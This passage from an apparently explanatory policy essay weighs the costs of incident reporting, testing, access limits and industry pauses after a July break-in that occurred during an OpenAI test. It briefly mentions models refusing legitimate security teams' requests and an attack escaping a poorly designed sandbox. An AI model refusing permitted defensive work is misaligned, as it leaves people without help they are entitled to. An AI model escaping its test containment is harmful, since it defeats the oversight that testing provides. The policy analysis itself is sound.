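Vetting has drawbacks too. A small company may not know that it needs access until already under attack, while large companies are more likely to have applied. The security company PromptArmor says that Anthropic's verification programme did not cover Fable 5, and that models with looser limits still refused requests from security teams. These claims need confirmation, but if they are right, even defenders who prepare in advance can be blocked.

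### Which measures are cheap enough

A precaution is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a loss by enough. Suppose a break-in would cost a company and its victims $50 million, and better containment of the company's agents costs $500,000 a year. The containment pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of a break-in by one percentage point, and nobody has to believe in extinction to accept that. A pause that costs $5 billion would have to prevent 100 such break-ins, so it needs a much larger danger to justify it. These figures are invented, but real precautions also differ greatly in cost:

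| Measure | Main costs | Worth it if the sceptics are mostly right? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Staff time, embarrassment, care with confidential details | Yes |
| Testing | Staff, computing power, some delay, and harm if a test escapes | Yes, for models that can act through tools |
| Access limits | Refusals of legitimate work, and an advantage for users with special access | Yes, if they are narrow and defenders can get past them quickly |
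| Pauses | Idle staff and computers, delayed products, ground lost to rivals | Only short ones, to fix a known fault |

Incident reporting is the easiest measure to justify. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, the day the break-in became public, to ask whether it had affected OpenAI. The two companies made the connection four days later. They might have made it sooner if they had exchanged technical details at once. Reporting also doesn't restrict any model, open or closed, and even a small developer can fill in the forms if they are short.

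Testing costs more, and because the July attack happened during a test, the cost has to include a secure place to run tests. OpenAI admitted that the stricter controls it introduced after the attack slowed its research. But LeCun blamed the attack on badly designed sandboxes, so he has little reason to object to paying for better ones. Ng's aviation comparison also supports testing, since engineers can't fix faults they haven't found. The resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as testing hospitals' defences, also help against attackers who have no AI.

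The case for access limits depends on how well they are designed. A filter that stops a stranger from building an attack but lets a vetted security team study one does much more good, relative to the harm it causes, than a filter that blocks both. Open models are the hardest case, because limits that people can remove after downloading give little protection, and a ban would take the models away from defenders such as Hugging Face.

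A company that stops for two weeks to repair a fault, as OpenAI did in August, can justify that as ordinary engineering. A long pause across the industry would delay useful products along with dangerous ones, and companies that refused to join would gain ground. Someone who shares Ng's view of the risk would reject such a pause, while someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent might consider these drawbacks minor, provided the pause lowered the risk.
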